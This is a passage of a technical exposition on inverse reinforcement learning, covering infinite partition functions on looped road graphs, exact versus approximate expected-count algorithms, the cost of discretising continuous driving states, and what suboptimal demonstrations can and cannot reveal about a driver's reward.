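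These steps make up one inner loop, which the computer repeats at every weight update. Each destination also needs its own backward pass, because $Z$ covers only routes to one goal. Trips from different homes to the same office can share a pass. Suppose we fit the Pittsburgh map with 500 sweeps in each direction, 1,000 destinations and 100 weight updates. The total is $900{,}000 \times 500 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 \times 100$, or 90 trillion steps. At a billion steps a second that takes 25 hours, but the work is easy to divide among processors because the destinations do not depend on one another.

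Snoswell and colleagues report a comparable figure for models fitted to taxi trips in Porto, Portugal. Their road graph had 292,604 states, and each model took about eight hours to train on a 24-core workstation. Training on a road graph of this size is therefore feasible as long as the graph stays sparse. The map determines the number of states in a road graph, whereas for continuous quantities the number depends on how finely we divide them.

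### When the sum over routes is infinite

Loops can also make the partition function infinite. If the street between B and C runs both ways, with a reward of −0.5 in each direction, one circuit of the loop has weight $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and $n$ circuits have weight $0.368^n$. These weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and $Z(A)$ rises from 0.353 to 0.606. However, the model now predicts that 37% of trips pass through B or C more than once, which is implausible for commuters.

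The sum over routes is always finite when a network has a single loop with negative rewards, but it may not be when there are two. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) shows that a solution need not exist, using a network in which a central junction has two-way streets to two others, each with its own street to the destination. If every street has a reward of −0.3, a round trip from the central junction to either neighbour has weight $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.549. Each additional round trip can go to either neighbour, so it multiplies the total weight of the routes by 1.098, and the sum over all routes grows without limit even though every reward is negative.

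City streets form loops, so paths can be arbitrarily long. In a large grid with four exits per junction, including the way back, there are about $4^n$ paths of $n$ streets. If each street has reward $r$, the total weight of these paths is roughly $(4e^r)^n$. The sum over all $n$ is finite only when $4e^r < 1$, which means $r < -\log 4$, or about −1.39. When $r$ is negative but above this threshold, each longer path has less weight, but the number of paths grows faster than the weight of each one falls.

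Barnes and colleagues prove a general version, which uses a square matrix of the weights of all streets between junctions other than the destination. The training loss is finite when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. The eigenvalue is always below 1 if the weights of the streets leaving each junction add up to less than 1. This condition is simpler to check, but it is not necessary.

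Convergence also slows near the threshold. In the large grid, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by roughly $4e^r$, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 11 sweeps at $r = -2$ and about 500 at $r = -1.4$.

The threshold is surprisingly hard to meet. The driver with routes A, B and C had a penalty of 0.322 per minute. If we ignore turns, the sum is finite at that penalty only if a block takes more than 4.3 minutes. When a block takes 30 seconds, each additional street multiplies the total weight by about 3.4.

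Ziebart and colleagues note that the partition function can diverge even when all rewards are negative, but that weights fitted to completed trips must give a finite sum. On a full grid with 30-second blocks, the fitted penalty must therefore exceed 2.77 per minute, even if the driver hardly minds spending another minute on the road. The figure of 0.322 came from a list of three routes. The size of the weights can show how consistently a driver picks the best route only relative to a given set of routes, and on a map full of loops it also depends on the number of possible detours.

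The sum can become infinite during the search even if it is finite at the final weights. Starting with all weights at zero, which worked for three routes, gives an infinite sum on the grid before the first step. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, describes the same problem in transport research, where the model is called recursive logit. Even if the starting weights and the true weights are both admissible, the optimiser may try inadmissible ones in between. Researchers have often responded by including only features that people dislike and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Neither guarantees a finite sum, and a model with only disliked features can't be used to test whether people enjoy a street. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and managed them by carefully choosing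 starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

Limiting the number of steps keeps the sum finite for any weights. Oyama's version limits how many choices each traveller can make and excludes any junction from which the destination can't be reached in the remaining steps. On a pedestrian network where the unlimited model failed numerically, Oyama could estimate a positive effect of street greenery, and the limited model also predicted routes better. However, long routes still dominate if the weights lie above the threshold, and if the limit is generous, the predicted walker uses most of the permitted steps. The estimated taste for greenery may therefore depend on the limit as well as on the walkers. Ziebart and colleagues were more restrictive in Pittsburgh and fitted the weights within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which also saved time.

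### Exact and approximate counts

When every turn has only one possible outcome and the sweeps have converged, the two passes give the exact expected counts. Snoswell and colleagues found that when outcomes are random, the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision compute the counts only approximately, and that most online implementations follow one of the two. Brian Ziebart confirmed the approximation in correspondence with them.

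The level crossing shows the source of the error. The 2008 formula gives the crossing a probability of 71% and treats the gates as open, so the expected trip takes 21.4 minutes. The backward pass also gives 71%, but the forward pass then uses the true chance of open gates, one half, and gives an expected trip of 35.7 minutes. The gradient of the likelihood should be computed from 21.4 minutes, so the algorithm adjusts the weights by the wrong amount.

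Snoswell and colleagues prove the point with an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published algorithm then expects equal time in all states whatever the reward weights, while the exact counts under the 2008 formula change with the weights. Those counts are exact in the sense that they follow the formula, but no one could achieve them, because actions make no difference to how much time is spent in the better states.

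Their exact algorithm includes the probability of each outcome in both passes. Like *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, it then combines the weight of everything before a transition, the transition itself, and the weight of everything after it. It also handles demonstrations of different lengths. The basic version takes time of order $|S|^2|A|L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the longest demonstration. They speed it up by adding a dummy state with zero reward, where finished trajectories stay until all have the same length. This reduces $L^2$ to $L$ and leaves the inferred reward unchanged. On small test problems it made the computation about 10 to 100 times faster, with the larger speedup on the larger problem.

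They measured the effect on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which the player crosses a slippery 16-cell grid and may fall through the ice. They used each algorithm to infer a reward from 50 demonstrations, planned the best policy for that reward, and measured how much value the policy lost under the true reward, summed over all cells. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 revision. The exact algorithm also gave the demonstrations a higher log-likelihood, −133 against −336 and −365, but this comparison is less informative because the exact algorithm maximises log-likelihood.

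The remaining loss of 55.2 comes from failed demonstrations. Even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations, the loss fell to zero. This is probably because the model treats chance outcomes as the player's choices, so it counts a fall through the ice as evidence that the player didn't mind falling. Discarding failures solves this on FrozenLake, but with human data it would mean deciding in advance which outcomes people wanted.

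In Porto, the exact algorithm also predicted routes better than the 2008 algorithm, which did far worse than choosing the shortest path. Each turn on a road map has only one possible outcome, so the level-crossing error can't explain that result. The cause may be how the implementation handles trips of different lengths.

When outcomes are random, the causal model from 2010 avoids the conflict between the passes, because a forward pass with the true transition probabilities gives the model's exact gradient. For the level crossing, the model predicts an average trip of 25.1 minutes.

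## Theory: the cost of discretising a continuous state space

The backward and forward passes need a finite list of states, but a map doesn't provide one for a motorway driver deciding whether to change lanes. If we divide each of $d$ continuous quantities into $N$ cells and treat each combination of cells as one state, we get $N^d$ states, so every additional quantity multiplies the number of states by $N$. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

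### Counting the states of a lane change

Suppose we describe the driver's own car by four quantities: its position along the road, its position across the road, its speed and its heading. Each neighbouring car adds three more, namely its distance ahead or behind, its position across the road and its speed. Twenty cells per quantity is coarse. On a 200-metre stretch of road each cell is 10 metres long, and if speeds range up to 40 metres a second, each speed cell spans 2 metres a second. At the standard 8 bytes per number, storing one value for every state takes the following amounts of memory:

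| Situation | Quantities | Cells per quantity | States | One table of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other cars | 4 | 20 | 160,000 | 1.3 megabytes |
| One neighbour | 7 | 20 | 1.28 billion | 10 gigabytes |
| Two neighbours | 10 | 20 | 10 trillion | 82 terabytes |
| One neighbour, double resolution | 7 | 40 | 164 billion | 1.3 terabytes |

An ordinary computer can hold the table for one neighbour but not for two. With one neighbour, doubling the resolution multiplies the number of states by $2^7$, or 128. A real lane change often involves three other cars (one ahead in each lane and one coming up behind), which means 13 quantities and about 82 quadrillion states at the original resolution.

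Computing time becomes a limit before memory does. With one neighbour, nine possible actions and an average over the 128 cells nearest to each next state, one sweep takes about 25 minutes at a billion steps a second. Running 100 sweeps for each of 100 weight updates would therefore take more than five months.

### A car that spreads out

Large cells keep the number of states down, but they change how the car moves. Suppose a car travels at a steady 10 metres a second, the cells are 10 metres long and the model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The car covers a tenth of a cell per step, so if we round its new position to the nearest cell centre, it never moves. The model therefore has to move it one whole cell with probability 0.1 and leave it in place otherwise, which at least gets the average speed right. Interpolating between the values of neighbouring cells is equivalent.

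After 100 steps, the number of cells the car has moved follows a binomial distribution with mean $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. The modelled car therefore covers 100 metres on average in ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, while the real car covers exactly 100 metres. The modelled car has about a 20% chance of being at least 30 metres ahead of the real car.

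Smaller cells reduce the spread slowly, to 20 metres with 5-metre cells and 10 metres with 2-metre cells. If all seven quantities need cells a fifth of the size, the number of states rises by a factor of $5^7$, or 78,125. A longer time step helps only at some speeds. With one-second steps, a car at 10 metres a second moves exactly one cell per step, but a car at 12 metres a second still has a spread of about 13 metres after ten seconds. The modelled driver can also react only once a second.

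These errors affect the inferred weights because the method evaluates a driver's choices using the model's predictions of their consequences. Suppose traffic has stopped 130 metres ahead and will clear in ten seconds. A driver who stays at 10 metres a second will still be 30 metres short of the queue when it clears, and slowing down early would waste 3 seconds. In the grid model, however, a driver who keeps going has a 20% chance of reaching the queue too soon and having to brake hard. If hard braking is as bad as a 30-second delay, then in the model keeping going is as bad on average as a delay of about 6 seconds, twice the delay from slowing down.

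A driver who sensibly keeps going on 95% of trips therefore appears to choose the worse option on those trips. If we hold the 30-second trade-off fixed and fit only the overall size of the weights, without letting their signs flip, the best fit is zero, which describes a driver who chooses at random.

Fitting both weights freely causes a different problem. The record contains no hard braking and the model predicts some, so matching feature counts keeps raising the penalty on hard braking, and no finite weights produce a match. Maximising the likelihood of the driver's actions lowers that penalty instead, because the driver's choice is more probable under the model if the driver is willing to risk hard braking. Gleave and Toyer's proof that the two procedures agree relies on chance events occurring in the record at about the rates the model assumes, but here the chance event exists only in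 the model.

A grid also hides differences within a cell. Suppose a driver always starts braking exactly 15 metres before a stop line. In the cell that covers 10 to 20 metres, the driver is cruising in about half of the recorded moments and braking in the other half. The model treats them all as choices in the same state, so it infers that the driver is indifferent between cruising and braking there, even though the driver always starts braking at the same point.

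### A limit on every algorithm

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that in the worst case no algorithm needs far fewer calculations than a uniform grid.

In their setting, the state has $n$ continuous quantities and the action has $m$, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The cost and the probability density of the next state are Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a cap on how steeply they can change. An algorithm learns about the problem through look-ups: it names a state, an action and a next state, and receives the cost and the density. It has to return the value function with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. As long as the cap on steepness is not too tight, the number of look-ups it needs on the hardest problems is at least proportional to

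$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the process quickly forgets where it started, $(1-\gamma)^2$ becomes $1-\gamma$, but the exponent stays the same.

The transition density depends on $n$ quantities for the present state, $n$ for the next state and $m$ for the action, so the exponent is $2n+m$. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the worst-case work by $2^{2n+m}$. With one neighbouring car and two controls, steering and acceleration, the factor is $2^{16}$, or 65,536. With two neighbours it is about 4.2 million. Counting cells in the one-neighbour case also gives $2^{16}$, because doubling the resolution produces 128 times as many states, so $128^2$ times as many pairs of present and next states, and four times as many actions.

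Chow and Tsitsiklis construct two problems that an algorithm cannot tell apart if it makes too few look-ups. In the first, the next state is uniformly random whatever the controller does, and the cost is the first coordinate of the state. To construct the second, they divide the space of all look-ups into small cubes. In some of the many cubes the algorithm leaves unexamined, they slightly raise the probability of low-cost next states and lower that of high-cost ones. A controller can do better in the second problem, but every look-up the algorithm made returns the same number in both, so it gives the same answer. If the two true answers differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, the algorithm's answer is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of the problems.

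Known grid methods need at most a constant multiple of the look-ups in this bound, so on the hardest problems a grid is about as good as any other method. Driving may well be easier than the hardest problems. If the present state and action determine the next state, there is no density to look up. The same hiding argument applies to the cost, but the cost depends on only $n+m$ quantities, so halving the error with one neighbour multiplies the work by at least 512 instead of 65,536. Chow and Tsitsiklis also expect a lower exponent for problems whose costs and densities have bounded higher derivatives.

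A more important qualification for inverse reinforcement learning is that the bound applies to computing values, while the inference needs a policy, and adding 100 to every value leaves the policy unchanged. The 1989 paper includes a short argument that the bound also applies to finding a nearly optimal policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, acknowledged that this argument is insufficient, but still considered the claim most likely true.

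### Random grids and the dispute over them

Randomness is very effective for computing averages. Finding the average of a function of $d$ quantities on a regular grid takes a number of points that grows exponentially with $d$, whereas a random sample of $M$ points has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for any $d$. The Bellman equation contains an average over next states. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, therefore proposed replacing the grid with randomly drawn states $m_1, \dots, m_M$ and solving

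$$\hat V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{\sum_i p(m_i\mid s,a)\,\hat V(m_i)}{\sum_i p(m_i\mid s,a)} \Big]$$

The method first solves the equation for the sampled states alone. The same formula then gives the value of any other state, which avoids a separate interpolation step that would bring back the curse of dimensionality. Rust proved that for a certain class of problems the work grows only polynomially with the number of quantities describing the state. The set of actions must be finite, because if the driver can choose any steering angle, finding the best one is a general optimisation problem, and random methods are known not to remove the curse from such problems.

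The sampled states also have to include some that the driver could plausibly reach next. Suppose a car's next state must fall within an interval covering a twentieth of the range of each of seven quantities. That region fills one part in 1.28 billion of the space, so a million random states will almost certainly all miss it. Landing one state there takes an average of 1.28 billion samples, as many as there were cells in the original grid. Rust called this the "needle in the haystack problem" in a companion paper.

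Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, showed that Rust's algorithm avoids the curse only if all but about $\log d$ of the $d$ state variables behave like random draws that don't depend on earlier states or actions.

Each quantity that depends on the present state narrows the range of likely next states and so raises the peak of the transition density, by a factor of 20 in the car example. With $k$ such quantities, the peak rises by a factor of $20^k$. Rust's proof allows the peak to grow no faster than some fixed power of $d$, which is why $k$ can grow no faster than $\log d$. Sampling mainly from common traffic situations doesn't help, because Bray (2021), in *Rust’s Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, obtained the same limit for every sampling distribution.

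In the abstract of a talk, *Randomness Does Not Break the Curse of Dimensionality Unless the Dynamic Program Is Trivial*, Bray went further and argued against treating randomness as a countermeasure at all. Rawat and Rust (2026) call the general applicability of randomisation "debated". Bray's word "trivial" seems too strong for economic models in which many of the variables are independent shocks. His conclusion looks right for driving, though, because a car's position, speed and heading a tenth of a second from now depend almost entirely on their present values. The theorem concerns growth as $d$ increases, so it doesn't settle the case of seven quantities, but the calculation with a million sampled states shows that the problem is already severe there.

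### Describing the value function with few parameters

Another way to avoid the grid is to assume that a formula with a few adjustable parameters can describe the value function. The oldest example is the setting of Kalman's 1964 inverse problem, where the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, so the value function is quadratic too. For seven quantities it needs a symmetric 7-by-7 matrix, which has 28 distinct entries, and standard algebra finds them in polynomial time. However, a quadratic cost describes traffic poorly. A car 10 metres ahead matters a great deal and one 100 metres ahead hardly matters, but a quadratic cost changes faster as the distance grows.

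Neural networks, or weighted sums of chosen basis functions, can represent more complicated shapes. Rawat and Rust describe how to fit such a function $V_\phi$ by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree as closely as possible at a sample of states. If the largest remaining discrepancy over all states is $\delta$, then $V_\phi$ is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value function. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a discrepancy of 1 allows an error of up to 100. The error may do less harm than its size suggests, because raising all values equally doesn't change the best action.

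The assumption about shape is essential because, as Rust points out, approximating an arbitrary function of many variables is itself subject to the curse of dimensionality, with or without randomness. Rawat and Rust cite a 1993 result by Barron that neural networks may avoid the curse for certain classes of sufficiently smooth functions. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen and two co-authors, 2025) has since given a proof for Bellman equations, based on a recursive approximation scheme. Even when a small network can represent the value function, one still has to find the right parameters, and Rawat and Rust warn that this search may also be subject to the curse because the fitting error can have many local minima.

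For inverse reinforcement learning, a fitted function can also remove the inner loop. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, use a single function $f$ for the reward of a state plus the discounted value of that state:

$$f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s), \qquad V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, f(s')$$

Suppose one action leads to a state with $f = -6$ and another to a state with $f = -8$. The value of the present state is the larger of the two, −6. If its own $f$ is −7 and there is no discounting, its reward must be −1. Every choice of $f$ satisfies the Bellman equation with some reward, so one can adjust $f$ to make the recorded actions likely and calculate the reward afterwards without planning. The method uses transition probabilities only for the states in the record, and the amount of computation grows in proportion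 to the number of actions. Replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives a maximum-entropy version.

The drawback is that the reward is whatever remains after subtracting the value from $f$. Ziebart and colleagues' model has to fit every trip with a few weights on minutes and turns, which limits what the reward can be. Without this limit, a flexible $f$ can fit the actions even when the reward it implies is odd. When Li and Burdick tested the method on a small simulated world, the inferred reward was most accurate partway through training, then became less accurate while the likelihood of the demonstrations continued to rise. They attribute this to overfitting.

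### Guarantees for the inferred reward

The results so far are mostly about planning. Inference also needs enough demonstrations, and in a large state space the demonstrator will never visit most states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, studied this problem for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a list of known features. The maximum-entropy model's reward is a weighted sum of features, but this doesn't guarantee that the transition probabilities are also linear in them.

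Lazzati and colleagues first considered the task of finding every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. They proved that even in a linear process, the number of demonstrated choices needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator follows a fixed rule and we can ask what they would do in any state, because an unobserved choice could rule out rewards that all the observed choices allow.

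They avoid this by grading each reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance under it. Suppose the reward for the commuter who always uses the motorway has a penalty of 1 per minute and 0.9 per turn. The total penalty is then 21.8 for the motorway and 21.2 for the back streets. This reward is strictly incompatible with the commuter's behaviour, but the shortfall is only 0.6, equivalent to 36 seconds of driving. If we allow a shortfall of up to a minute, we accept the reward. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, sorts rewards in this way, and in a linear process the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of states.

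The guarantee assumes a demonstrator who is optimal under the true reward, so it does not cover the imperfect choices from which the maximum-entropy method infers trade-offs. Linear transitions are also a strong assumption for driving, because they require every distribution over next states to be a combination of a few fixed distributions, one per feature. If each action has one certain outcome, the distributions for different next states are linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as possible next states. A road graph with 300,000 reachable segments would need at least 300,000 features. Jamieson notes in lecture slides on the theory of reinforcement learning that each result of this kind depends on "a specific structural assumption".

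In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024), Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues allow both states and actions to be continuous. They assume Lipschitz continuity, as Chow and Tsitsiklis do, and search for a cost function and a value function together, each a weighted sum of basis functions. For every state and action, the immediate cost plus the discounted expected future cost must be at least the value of the current state, with equality for the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits. If these conditions hold to within $\varepsilon$, the demonstrator's behaviour is within $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred cost, which is $101\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

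There are infinitely many such conditions, so Kamoutsi and colleagues impose them at a random sample of states and actions. This turns the inference into a single convex optimisation problem with no inner loop. They also show that the error depends on how closely the basis functions can reproduce the true cost and value functions.

The curse of dimensionality may recur at either step. A value function with fine detail in seven quantities could need as many basis functions as a grid has cells. Random conditions can miss a small region where the inferred cost is badly wrong, just as Rust's random states can miss the region a car will enter next.

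### Why a road graph stays small

A road graph avoids the exponential growth because its state is a single variable, the segment the car is on. Rust notes that the work needed to solve a finite problem grows polynomially with the number of states and exponentially only with the number of variables that define a state. Doubling a map's area at the same street density roughly doubles the number of segments. The work per sweep doubles too because the graph stays sparse, although longer trips require more sweeps.

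A grid of positions alone would also grow with area. A square of 30 by 30 kilometres contains 9 million cells of 10 by 10 metres. The number of states grows much faster when we add speed and heading. With 20 cells for each, the grid has 3.6 billion states, not counting other cars. A road graph also avoids spreading the car's position over several cells, because each action takes the driver to the end of a segment and the model never has to represent part of a move.

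These advantages last only if the driver's choices depend on nothing but the current road segment. If they also depend on the fuel level, dividing it into 20 levels turns Pittsburgh's 300,000 segments into 6 million states. If they depend instead on which segment one other car is on, there are 90 billion states. Leaving such variables out keeps the computation manageable but restricts what we can infer. For example, we can infer from route choices on a road graph how a driver trades travel time against turns, but not how much room the driver likes to leave to the car in front, because no state in the model records that distance.

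## Theory: what suboptimal demonstrations reveal and hide

Leaving something out of the state limits what we can infer and can also make a sensible choice look like a mistake. For the driver with routes A, B and C, the estimate that a turn is as bad as 39 seconds of driving depends on the trips by B and C being mistakes, but other explanations fit the same record.

### Four drivers with one record

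| Driver | Why the driver takes B on 40% of trips | Better route on a new trip: 15 minutes with 4 turns, or 17 minutes with none |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes turns | Each turn is as bad as 39 seconds, so B is only slightly worse than A, and the driver sometimes slips | 17 minutes |
| Is misinformed | Doesn't mind turns, but believes that B takes 20.7 minutes instead of 22 | 15 minutes |
| Likes the river | Doesn't mind turns, but the view along B is worth 1.3 minutes | 15 minutes, even if the other route has the same view |
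| Uses a traffic app | Doesn't mind turns, and takes whichever route is fastest that day | Whichever is faster that day |

The rows illustrate a random slip, a systematic error, a preference missing from the features, and a state description too coarse to record what the driver knew. The misinformed driver and the river lover also slip at random, as often as the driver who dislikes turns. If B is the fastest route on 40% of days and C on 10%, all four drivers split their trips 50%, 40% and 10%. A maximum-entropy model with minutes and turns as its features therefore fits the same weights to all four drivers and recommends the 17-minute route to each, although on an ordinary day only the driver who dislikes turns would want it.

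The model handles random slips better than other errors, provided that worse slips are rarer. Someone who errs in this way is usually called Boltzmann-rational. Some slips don't follow this pattern. Suppose a driver always means to take route A but, out of weekend habit, ends up on route B on 40% of trips. If roadworks added 10 minutes to B, the fitted model would predict that B's share falls to about 3%, but the driver would still end up there 40% of the time.

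A missing preference does less damage when it is unrelated to the measured features, because it then looks much like extra noise. But here the river runs along the only route without turns, so a liking for the view appears in the model as a dislike of turning.

*Data for IRL*, a research summary on an internet forum, gives an example of missing state information. Someone walks to one corner to fetch a key and then to another to open a chest. If the record omits whether the person has the key, the original maximum-entropy method assigns some reward along the path and doesn't recover the connection between the key and the chest. According to the post, the causal version handles this case much better but doesn't solve the general problem.

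### When no reward makes the behaviour best

Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule needs a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives. No such reward exists for a driver who splits trips 50/40/10 among routes A, B and C. The average reward of the trips is a weighted average of the three routes' rewards, so it can equal the best of them only if all three are the same. That happens only when the weights on minutes and turns are both zero.

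In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues made this objection to maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich had published two years earlier. They wrote that the situation arises quite often, for instance because the behaviour is imperfect or the planning model captures only part of the relevant state.

Maximum margin planning makes some allowance for imperfect behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes its slack variables, which let an alternative score higher than the demonstrated behaviour, with a penalty. This allowance doesn't help much here. In a simple version, the chosen route should score at least 1 more than every other, and the method penalises any shortfall. At zero weights, every trip falls short by 1. Raising A's score above the other two by a small amount $d$ reduces the shortfall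 to $1-d$ on the half of the trips that use A and increases it to $1+d$ on the other half, so the average stays at 1. Lowering C's score below B's increases the shortfall on trips that use C and doesn't reduce it on any others. Because the method also penalises large weights, it chooses zero weights, even though the driver takes A five times as often as C. The maximum-entropy model uses that ratio to estimate the cost of a minute.

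### Errors or hidden reasons

Even if the driver dislikes turns and the fitted weights are correct, we can read the formula in two ways that lead to opposite recommendations.

If the trips by B and C are errors, the driver would be better off taking A every time. B is worse than A by 0.22 units of reward and C by 1.61, so the errors reduce the reward by an average of $0.4 \times 0.22 + 0.1 \times 1.61 = 0.25$ units per trip, equivalent to about 47 seconds of driving.

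In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, the driver makes no errors. Besides its visible value $Q(a)$, each option $a$ has a further reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that the driver knows and the observer doesn't, such as an errand on the way. The driver takes the option with the largest $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the hidden rewards are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the observer sees option $a$ with probability

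$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(a')/\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the hidden rewards vary. With $\sigma = 1$ this is the formula we fitted.

Under this reading, making the driver always take A would leave them worse off. If the hidden rewards average zero, choosing freely is worth the soft value of the starting point, which exceeds the reward of A by 0.69, or about 2 minutes and 9 seconds of driving. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy term in the maximum-entropy objective equals the average hidden reward of the chosen option. Here the entropy is 0.94, equivalent to almost 3 minutes. Sometimes choosing other options loses visible reward equivalent to 47 seconds, and subtracting this leaves the same 2 minutes and 9 seconds.

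The soft Bellman equation suits choices made for hidden reasons better than choices made in error. It gives the starting point a higher value than the best route, which makes sense for someone who will learn something useful before choosing. Someone who will make mistakes should expect less than the best route offers, in this case 0.25 units less. Ramachandran and Amir's model uses ordinary Bellman values, so Rawat and Rust interpret its randomness as optimisation error.

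Rawat and Rust also doubt that people care about the entropy of their choices for its own sake. They cite a result by Matejka and McKay, in which the same formula describes a one-off choice by someone for whom learning about the options takes effort. Such a driver would benefit from information that is easier to get, but neither of the other readings would lead us to offer that first.

The hidden-reasons reading requires fresh, independent hidden rewards at every step, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call restrictive and attribute to computational convenience. On a road graph, the driver would get new reasons at every junction, but a closed bridge stays closed for the whole trip. Better records can help decide between the readings. If they show that the driver took B on days when A was jammed, traffic belongs in the state, and less randomness is left to explain.

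### Belief or preference

The misinformed driver has a penalty of 0.322 per minute and none per turn, and believes that B takes 20.693 minutes, 0.693 more than A. The perceived difference between A and B is therefore $0.322 \times 0.693 = 0.223$, which gives odds of 5 to 4 for A over B. C is still 5 minutes slower than A, which gives odds of 5 to 1 for A over C. The driver who dislikes turns and knows the correct times has the same odds. The route shares provide two log-odds, which are enough to determine two weights but not an unknown belief as well. Recording more trips makes the estimates of these two log-odds more precise but doesn't provide a third.

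Someone who takes B this often would probably notice how long it takes, so the problem is more realistic for roads that people avoid. *Data for IRL* describes someone who takes the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes they know about the shortcut may conclude that something along the longer route attracts them.

If the misinformed driver is wrong only about route B, a different trip can expose the error. Suppose two routes take equally long and one has two more turns. The driver who dislikes turns takes the straighter route on about 60% of trips, and the misinformed driver on 50%. But if the misinformed driver believes that every turn takes 39 seconds longer than it does, the two drivers behave identically on every trip in every city. We could tell them apart only by giving them the correct times. If the misinformed driver believed the correction,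 his route shares would change to 58%, 30% and 12%, while the other driver's would stay the same.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The opposite approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want only to win the game. This let them infer what servers believe about the effect of serving in each direction, and they attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

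### What other environments can identify

Even with correct beliefs and the correct choice formula, very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Choose any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell studied this change, called potential shaping, in 1999. Suppose a motorway ramp leads to junction J, there is no discounting, and $h$ is 5 at J and 0 everywhere else. The change adds 5 to the reward for every road into J and subtracts 5 from the reward for every road out. A trip that passes through J keeps the same total reward, so no record of completed trips can reveal the change. Now suppose a diversion makes the ramp lead somewhere else. The ramp keeps its extra 5, but no later loss cancels it, so the altered reward predicts that more drivers will take the ramp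 than the original reward does.

Rawat and Rust give an even simpler case, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly. In the example of the three routes, its only explanation for the trips by A is that the driver likes A.

A reward based only on minutes and turns rules out most of these alternatives, so two log-odds were enough to fit the commuter. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state, for example zero for leaving a market. This assumption determines all the other rewards, given the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If it is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but may predict the wrong response to a change.

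Observing the same person in another environment provides evidence about their preferences. In the ramp example, we could compare the driver's choices before and after the diversion. Rawat and Rust report several results of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors.

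Differences in discounting between people are informative because a component of the reward that cancels out for one person can affect another person's behaviour. For example, a loan that involves receiving 99 now and paying back 100 one step later is worth nothing to someone with a discount factor of 0.99, but it is worth 1 to someone with a factor of 0.98.

With limited data, how much the environments differ also matters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, cited by Rawat and Rust, found that two environments may satisfy the formal condition for transferring a reward and still be too similar for the reward to be estimated accurately. Full identification isn't always necessary, though. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that some predictions about new policies are the same under every reward that fits the data.

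### Why simplicity cannot settle it

These results require knowing how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They define a planner as the rule that turns a reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer must find a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R)$ is the observed policy. To give the observer the best possible chance, they assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person does in every state.

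Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the observer does to help, the loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs are very close to this lower limit. One combines a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with a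 reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does.

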